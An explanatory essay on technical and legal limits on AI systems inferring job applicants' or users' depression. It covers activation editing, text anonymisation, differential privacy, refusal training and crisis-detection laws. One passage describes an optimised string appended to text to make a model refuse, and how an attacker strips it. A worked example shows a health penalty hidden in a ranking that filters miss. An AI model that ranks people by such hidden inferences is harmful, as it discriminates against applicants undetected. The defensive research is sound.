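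Their proof assumes that everything else about a person is independent of the attribute. This is roughly reasonable for "he" and "she" in a biography. It is false for depression, because a work gap, a flat tone and a low score on emotional stability are useful to know in their own right but are also associated with the illness. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when such information is entangled with the attribute, nobody can fully erase the attribute and fully preserve the information. In a simulation, small departures from independence caused only slight damage, which is encouraging for an attribute whose proxies are mostly weak.

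Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without damaging the data, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it. Language models are unlikely to encrypt information about an applicant's health, but the conjecture is a good reason to ask which classifiers a vendor's guarantee covers.

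### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks asked whether editing a model's activations would make its hiring decisions fairer. As with an ordinary probe, they needed a direction for each attribute, in this case race and gender. They took invented scenarios in which names or explicit statements indicated a person's race and gender, averaged the model's activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as the direction.

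They then moved every applicant to the midpoint. If u is the direction for race, scaled to length 1, and b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

For instance, if texts about White people average 4 along this direction and texts about Black people average 2, the edit sets every text to 3. The researchers applied this edit to every token at every layer, for race and gender together. They first tried setting the position to zero, but this damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that the models stopped giving valid answers.

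The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model recommended Black candidates than White candidates for an interview when the prompt described Meta's company culture. A negative figure means the model recommended White candidates more often. Each figure is an average over four instructions not to discriminate. In the last two columns, an affiliation with a historically Black or mostly White college was the only clue to race.

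| Model | Names, before | Names, after | Colleges, before | Colleges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The college results are the most relevant to proxies. The edit removed most of the effect of naming a college. It has a considerable advantage over deleting clues from the CV because it does not need a list of proxies.

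The averages hide somewhat larger gaps under individual instructions. With one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma 3 12B recommended candidates from the mostly White colleges 4.5 points more often. With another, it recommended women 5.4 points more often than men. The study used only 111 CVs, so some of this is probably noise.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models recommended for interviews. Gemma 3 12B went from recommending 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates to recommending 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a new rate higher than both old ones. Mistral's rates fell from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both. After such an edit, an employer would need to reset its cut-off and check that the model still ranks candidates sensibly.

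The models lost little of their general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 lost 0.5, the larger Gemma 3 model lost 1.1, and the smaller one lost 3.7.

These experiments support the claim that race no longer influences the models' decisions, but the researchers acknowledge that some representations of it may remain. The evidence is also empirical, so it covers only the models and prompts they tested. They cite a less successful attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), who removed a race-related part of two smaller models' activations. This roughly halved the bias, but the edit worked poorly when the prompt changed.

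### Would the same edit work for depression?

A vendor would first need to find a direction for depression. Karvonen and Marks could use names as an easy, clear signal of race, but psychiatric history has no equivalent. The vendor could look for the direction by comparing texts that mention recovering from depression with texts that mention recovering from a broken leg. That direction might respond to an unexplained gap and a flat letter, just as the direction for race responded to colleges. But a gap is a much weaker clue to depression than Howard University is to race, so a model may react to the gap without estimating whether the person has depression, which would leave the edit with no estimate to remove.

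Alternatively, the vendor could use letters from volunteers and label them by psychiatric history. Such labels are often wrong, but random errors do surprisingly little harm. Suppose the labels miss a share m of the people who have had depression and wrongly include a share f of those who haven't. If the errors have nothing to do with how people write, then

Cov(h, label) = (1 − m − f) × Cov(h, true history)

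Labels that missed 40% of cases and included 5% of people without the condition would shrink the covariance to 55% of its true size without changing its direction. An edit that reduced the covariance with these labels to zero would therefore also reduce the covariance with the true history to zero.

The errors are unlikely to be random, though. Medical records identify people who sought help, so the direction would partly represent a tendency to see a doctor. Labels based on keywords would identify people who write about depression, so the edit would do least to protect applicants who don't mention it.

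The number of volunteers matters too. He and colleagues fitted their erasers for faces on tens of thousands of images, each represented by 768 numbers, and linear classifiers still did slightly better than chance on new faces. A vendor with 1,000 letters would have fewer people than there are numbers in a large language model's activations, so equal averages among the volunteers would be little evidence of equal averages among new applicants.

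Erasure can also make a rating harder to justify to the people it scores when a model has several proxies for a condition. Suppose a model represents work gaps by one number and gloomy writing by another, and that the two numbers have the same variance and are higher by the same amount among people who have had depression. LEACE then removes the sum of the two numbers and keeps their difference. If the rating penalises gaps, an applicant with a long gap and an equally gloomy letter no longer loses points, because the two numbers cancel out. A cheerful applicant who took the same two years off to raise children still loses the full amount, and a gloomy applicant without a gap gains points, even though the average score no longer depends on depression.

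If the vendor also erased employment gaps and gloomy tone separately, it would remove information that an employer may lawfully use. Recent experience matters in many jobs, and tone matters in a cover letter for an advertising job. Belrose and colleagues' work illustrates how much erasure can harm a model that relies heavily on the erased information. They used LEACE to erase grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions made no difference.

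Depression is a much narrower concept than the difference between nouns and verbs, so erasing it should harm the model's performance less. It still overlaps with sadness, tiredness and worry, which a general-purpose model has to understand. A chatbot that could no longer recognise despair would be worse at responding to a user in danger. A vendor can avoid most of this loss by applying the edit only while the model rates job applications. The model would still be able to infer depression, so the vendor could promise only that the model doesn't use this ability in its ratings.

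## What can limits on inputs and outputs guarantee?

A vendor can also control a model's inputs and outputs without changing its activations. Removing a fact from the inputs guarantees that the system can't use it, but only if the remaining inputs don't reveal it. Limits on outputs can keep a diagnosis out of a report, but they don't stop a system from ranking applicants by an estimate of their health.

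### Dropping fields

The simplest limit is to delete a field before the model reads the application. In the earlier example, a gloomy questionnaire, a flat letter and a two-year gap together raised the probability of past depression from 20% to 49%. Deleting the questionnaire lowers it to 39%, and deleting the gap instead lowers it to 33%. Deleting both leaves only the letter and lowers it to about 25%.

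Deleting the dates of each job is not enough to hide an employment gap. If the CV still shows that the applicant graduated in 2012 and has twelve years' experience, a model reading it in 2026 can infer that two years are missing. The employer should also delete the dates from every application, because if applicants can choose whether to show them, people with gaps will hide them more often and a missing date will become a proxy.

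A stricter employer could reduce each application to the few facts it needs, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence and at least five years' experience. Ten yes-or-no facts allow only 1,024 possible applications, so an auditor could test the system on all of them. But a person has to be able to check each fact. If a language model reads the letter and reports whether the applicant "communicates well", its answer may depend on the flat tone that the employer meant to exclude.

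### Rewriting the text

A cover letter is free text, so it has no fields to delete. Ordinary anonymisation software masks names, addresses and similar items, but it does little to hide facts that a reader can infer from other details. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked over to see "this left shark thing" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the "left shark" was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

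The method uses two language models. The first tries to infer personal attributes from the text and explains which clues it used. The second removes those clues or makes them vaguer, for instance by changing "my husband" to "my partner". The models repeat these steps on the edited text for up to five rounds.

Staab and colleagues tested this on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the attacker. The attacker inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text, 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial anonymiser had masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. Rewriting without the first model's explanations left the attacker about ten percentage points more accurate.

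Rewriting also preserved more of the original meaning than masking did. Fifty people rated how well a sample of anonymised texts kept that meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rewritten texts scored 0.73 against 0.47 for the masked ones. But the score for rewriting fell with each round, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three.

The method hid precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases but still got the country right in 46.1%. Sometimes the attacker could infer a fact from the topic alone. For example, after the rewriter had removed every mention of the writer's sex from a comment about lipstick, the attacker could still guess the writer's sex.

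The tests covered the same eight attributes as Staab's earlier study. The researchers mention mental health only as a subject for future work, and it would probably be harder. Depression is a broad attribute with no equivalent of the left shark, so the first model would find few specific clues. The second model might have to change the tone of the whole letter. That may be acceptable for a warehouse job, but an employer hiring a copywriter wants to see how the applicant writes.

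Staab and colleagues also say that fooling one attacker more often does not guarantee protection against a stronger attacker or one with background knowledge. An employer has such knowledge because it also holds the CV.

Someone also has to run the software, and Wang and colleagues, who found that most people can't hide clues in their own writing, conclude that privacy can't depend on users being vigilant. An applicant who sends her letter to an online model for rewriting reveals the original to another company. Running the model on her own computer avoids this. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model nearly matched GPT-4 in Staab's tests, but it is too large for most people's computers, and *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that methods of this kind can ruin a text when a smaller local model does the rewriting.

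Buyers should check what a product tries to hide. *Anonpsy* (2026) is about de-identifying psychiatric case histories, and one of its prompts instructs a language model to change the patient's age, job and hobbies but preserve the diagnosis and the severity of the symptoms. This is sensible for a textbook, whose readers need to learn about the illness without recognising the patient. A job applicant needs the diagnosis and symptoms hidden instead, because the employer already knows who she is.

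### Adding text that makes a model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* tests a more targeted way of rewriting and a defence that leaves the writer's words unchanged. The rewriting method tells the second model which words the attacker is likely to rely on and how it reasons. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the guessing, guessing accuracy on one set of synthetic comments fell from 71.2% to 26.7%. Staab's method did about as well (25.7%), but on another synthetic dataset, accuracy fell to 33.9% with the new method and 41.9% with Staab's.

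The rewritten text can be very vague. In one example, a James Bond fan's description of himself as "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city", and the Bond films became "those famous movies". The same rewriting would remove employers' names and most evidence of skills from a job applicant's CV.

The other defence adds a string of strange text to the end of a comment. The researchers find the string by trial and error, replacing a few tokens at a time and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". The defence cut the accuracy of a small Llama 3.1 model from 57.1% to zero. The search requires the model's probabilities for possible next words, so the researchers used it only on open models.

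An attacker who expects this defense can undo much of its effect. When GPT-4o removed suspicious text before the Llama model read the comment, accuracy rose back to 33.9%.

Even if the string worked perfectly, it would do little for a job applicant. It makes a model refuse to answer questions about someone's age or income, but an employer would ask the model to rate her. If the string made the model refuse that too, she would presumably lose the interview, and the employer might accuse her of tampering. These tests didn't cover mental health either.

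### Private training protects other people

If a vendor advertises a mental health model as "privacy-preserving", this usually means that the vendor has protected the people whose data trained it. *FedMental* (Abdelkadir, Ratnam and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on data from about 5,700 users of X. Nearly half of the users were labelled as depressed, typically because they had posted about a diagnosis.

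The first method, *federated learning*, keeps each person's posts on their own device. The device trains a copy of the model and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central server, which combines them with changes from other devices. In a simulation, the best federated model scored slightly lower than the best model trained in the ordinary way, with an F1 score of 83.2 compared with 85.6.

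Changes to the weights can still reveal something about the posts, so the researchers added differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. They capped the size of each person's contribution and added random noise to it. With ε = 50, the score of a BERT-based model fell from 77.6 to 50.6.

That is a very poor tradeoff, because ε = 50 guarantees almost nothing. Under the basic definition, one person's data could make a result exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, times more likely. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, which is still large, and the score was 34.9, exactly what a program would get by labelling everyone in the test "not depressed".

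Abdelkadir and colleagues think the noise obscured words that are informative but rare. At ε = 100, the model still relied partly on words such as "prescribed" and "aching". At ε = 10, the words it relied on included "penguins" and "witchcraft". Their explanation makes sense because differential privacy is designed to weaken anything the model could learn from only a few people.

*DP-CARE* (2025) reports a much smaller loss for a model that detects stress in Reddit posts. Its F1 score fell only from 80.6 to 78.1, with ε at about 3. The researchers kept an existing language model, MentalBERT, fixed and trained only a classifier with 1,538 weights on top of it, so the noise had far less to disrupt. But the guarantee is narrower because it covers single posts, whereas Abdelkadir and colleagues tried to protect everything a person had written. It also doesn't cover the people whose posts were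 used to train MentalBERT, which learned from about 13 million sentences in Reddit forums on topics such as depression and anxiety.

Neither method protects an applicant whom the finished model assesses. The noisiest models in *FedMental* would have protected her only because they no longer worked.

### Refusing to state an inference

On the output side, a developer can train a model to decline questions about someone's traits. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could listen to speech, describes an early test. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for *ungrounded inferences*, which it defined as conclusions about a speaker that nobody could reach from the audio alone, such as how intelligent she is. It called conclusions that the audio could plausibly support, such as the speaker's accent, *sensitive trait attribution*. The model was supposed to answer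 these requests cautiously, for example by saying that someone "sounds like" they have a British accent.

The released model responded correctly to 84% of the test requests, up from 60% for an early version. The score counts both refusals and cautious answers, so it doesn't show how often the model refused when it should have. OpenAI's examples of ungrounded inferences include personality traits and sexual preference but not mental health. Depression doesn't fit either category well, because it can change how a person speaks, but the sound of a voice is weak evidence of it.

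OpenAI gave less detail about the voice models it released in July. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists identifying sensitive traits among the things testers tried, and reports that later rounds of testing confirmed that the safeguards were robust. It gives no score for this category, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new models do better than GPT-4o.

For text, refusals seem rare. According to *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, ordinary requests to guess a stranger's attributes don't trigger the refusals that a request for bomb-making instructions would.

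A vendor can add a filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks forbidden content. A filter that looks for the word "depression" would block a report that an applicant had managed a depression clinic but allow a report that she "may lack resilience". A language model used as a filter would make fewer such mistakes, but it would have to identify which ordinary criticisms are really remarks about health.

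An employer can prevent a system from writing remarks about applicants' health by accepting only a fixed format, such as a score or a yes or no. But even a yes-or-no answer can reveal whether an applicant has had depression. The answer can carry one bit of information, and if one applicant in five has had depression, finding out whether a particular applicant has had it takes only 0.72 bits on average.

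### A ranking with no forbidden words

Suppose a system scores each applicant's skill and estimates the probability that she has had depression. It subtracts a quarter of a point from the skill score for every percentage point of that probability, then shows the employer only a list of names.

| Applicant | Skill | Estimated probability of depression | Final score | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
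| Hugo | 76 | 10% | 73.50 | 1 |
| Grace | 78 | 20% | 73.00 | 2 |
| Farid | 80 | 33% | 71.75 | 3 |
| Elif | 82 | 49% | 69.75 | 4 |

The list ranks the applicants from least to most likely to have had depression, which is the exact reverse of their order by skill. A filter would block nothing, because the list contains only four names. A trained refusal wouldn't help either, because the employer asked only for the best candidates.

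The employer can't see any of this from the list, but a counterfactual audit could reveal it. If a livelier letter and a different questionnaire lowered her estimated probability to 20%, her score would rise to 77 and she would move from last place to first.

Developers can also restrict their customers by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from profiling people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes. They also forbid inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who asked for a list of emotionally fragile applicants would clearly break these rules. But an employer who asked for a ranking by suitability and received the list above wouldn't know anything was wrong, and OpenAI would see only an ordinary request.

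### What an assistant may remember and use

Developers make separate promises to people who use their chatbots directly. OpenAI states in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that it doesn't "process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". The wording resembles an exception in California's privacy law, which lets people limit how a company uses their sensitive data but exempts data that the company doesn't use to infer characteristics.

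OpenAI's promise covers only what it intends to infer, so it doesn't rule out a model picking up signs of depression while answering a question about something else. It also covers only inferences from sensitive data, but an estimate of someone's mental health can start from her writing style or work history. The policy doesn't cover data that OpenAI processes on behalf of business customers, and a hiring vendor using its models would normally be one.

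OpenAI also has a rule about memory. When it gave ChatGPT the ability to save facts about users, it wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was steering the model away from remembering health details unless a user asks it to. A more recent help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, repeats this.

The rule made more sense when ChatGPT's memory was a short list of saved notes. In April 2025, OpenAI let it draw on all of a user's past chats, as Willison (2025) describes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources, depending on the user's plan and region. Not saving a note about a user's breakdown makes little difference if the model can look up the conversation in which the user described it. Garimella reports in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that OpenAI's FAQ now warns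 that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it. Users can delete memories, turn the feature off or use a temporary chat.

The rules on advertising also depend on where the information comes from. OpenAI personalises ads for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. Its *Health privacy policy* rules out using data synced from a connected health account to target ads or train foundation models. OpenAI may still use conversations that refer to this data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. These limits on synced data don't cover a user who types that she feels hopeless, so she has to rely on other rules and her own ad settings.

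Targeted ads can reveal an inference without stating it. If a company showed an ad for a therapy app only to users it believed were depressed, the advertiser could conclude that anyone who clicked on it was probably in that group.

Employees have particular reason to be careful on a company account because, under OpenAI's policy, the administrators of a business account may be able to read what its users write. Someone who discusses her low mood with ChatGPT on such an account may reveal it to her employer, even if the model never infers or remembers anything.

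### The duty to notice distress

Developers are also trying to make chatbots better at recognising poor mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update meant to help ChatGPT notice signs of distress more reliably and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on the update and says it led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

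In the safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, another language model mainly checked whether each of ChatGPT's answers contained anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. These tests measured how well ChatGPT responds, not how often it correctly recognises distress. A chatbot could do well on them and still treat many contented users as if they were in crisis.

OpenAI goes further with its newer voice models. Its software checks conversations as they happen and can interrupt the model, show the user where to find support or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. In that case, OpenAI infers something about the teenager's state of mind and deliberately tells the parent.

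OpenAI asks its models both to protect sensitive information and to respond to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. According to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included rules to protect people's privacy and restrict sensitive personal data. It also included rules to support users in mental health discussions and to try to prevent imminent harm. A model can't do either of these well if it must ignore how the user seems to be feeling.

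Two states have made this kind of detection a legal duty for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies offering these chatbots to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for referring that user to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

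California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol that includes crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must tell the state each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information about users. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

Both laws exclude bots that only provide customer service, so they probably don't cover most hiring software. They also concern what a user *expresses*, and neither requires a company to estimate whether someone has ever been depressed. This makes the conflict with privacy smaller than it first appears, but some conflict remains because people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly. The probes described earlier missed many self-harm posts that used figurative language. A user who writes that someone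 else can have her cat after Friday might be planning suicide or going on holiday. A chatbot has to infer which she means, and a law against all inference about mental health would prohibit that.

### A ban on inference or limits on its use

The same inference can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another, even if it is equally accurate in both. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a risk of suicide, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 people who are at risk and 999 who aren't:

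P(at risk | flagged) = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Showing a helpline number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm compared with the benefit of reaching 90 who may, but sending all 1,089 names to their employers would be indefensible.

For a chatbot, limits on use, storage and sharing therefore make more sense than a ban. A company could send the detector's result only to the part of the system that chooses a response. It could keep the result out of memory and advertising and delete it when the conversation ends, while still keeping a count of referrals for California's annual report. An auditor can check much of this from records of which programs read the result and where they store it. Checking that nothing in a model's activations indicates distress is much harder, as the research on probing shows.

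Exceptions weaken these limits. OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for safety or legal reasons, and a conversation about suicide seems more likely than most to be kept. Limits on sharing have similar exceptions. An alert to a parent might save a teenager's life, but it might also reveal the teenager's distress to someone who is contributing to it. A company can also change its policy, so a promise about how it will use data is more reliable when a law backs it. The consent rule in Washington's My Health My Data Act comes close to providing that backing.

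The case for a ban is stronger in hiring. Before a job offer, an employer has no good reason to estimate an applicant's mental health, so banning deliberate estimates would do little harm. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work takes this approach for biometric data, with an exception for medical and safety reasons.

Such an exception would still be useful in a job interview. If an applicant tells an AI interviewer that she is thinking of killing herself, the software should give her a helpline number and keep the remark out of her score. The employer can keep it out by having one program respond to her and another rate only her answers about the job. But those answers may still sound flat, and the rating program may mark her down for it, so the employer would also have to test whether her score changes when only her tone changes.
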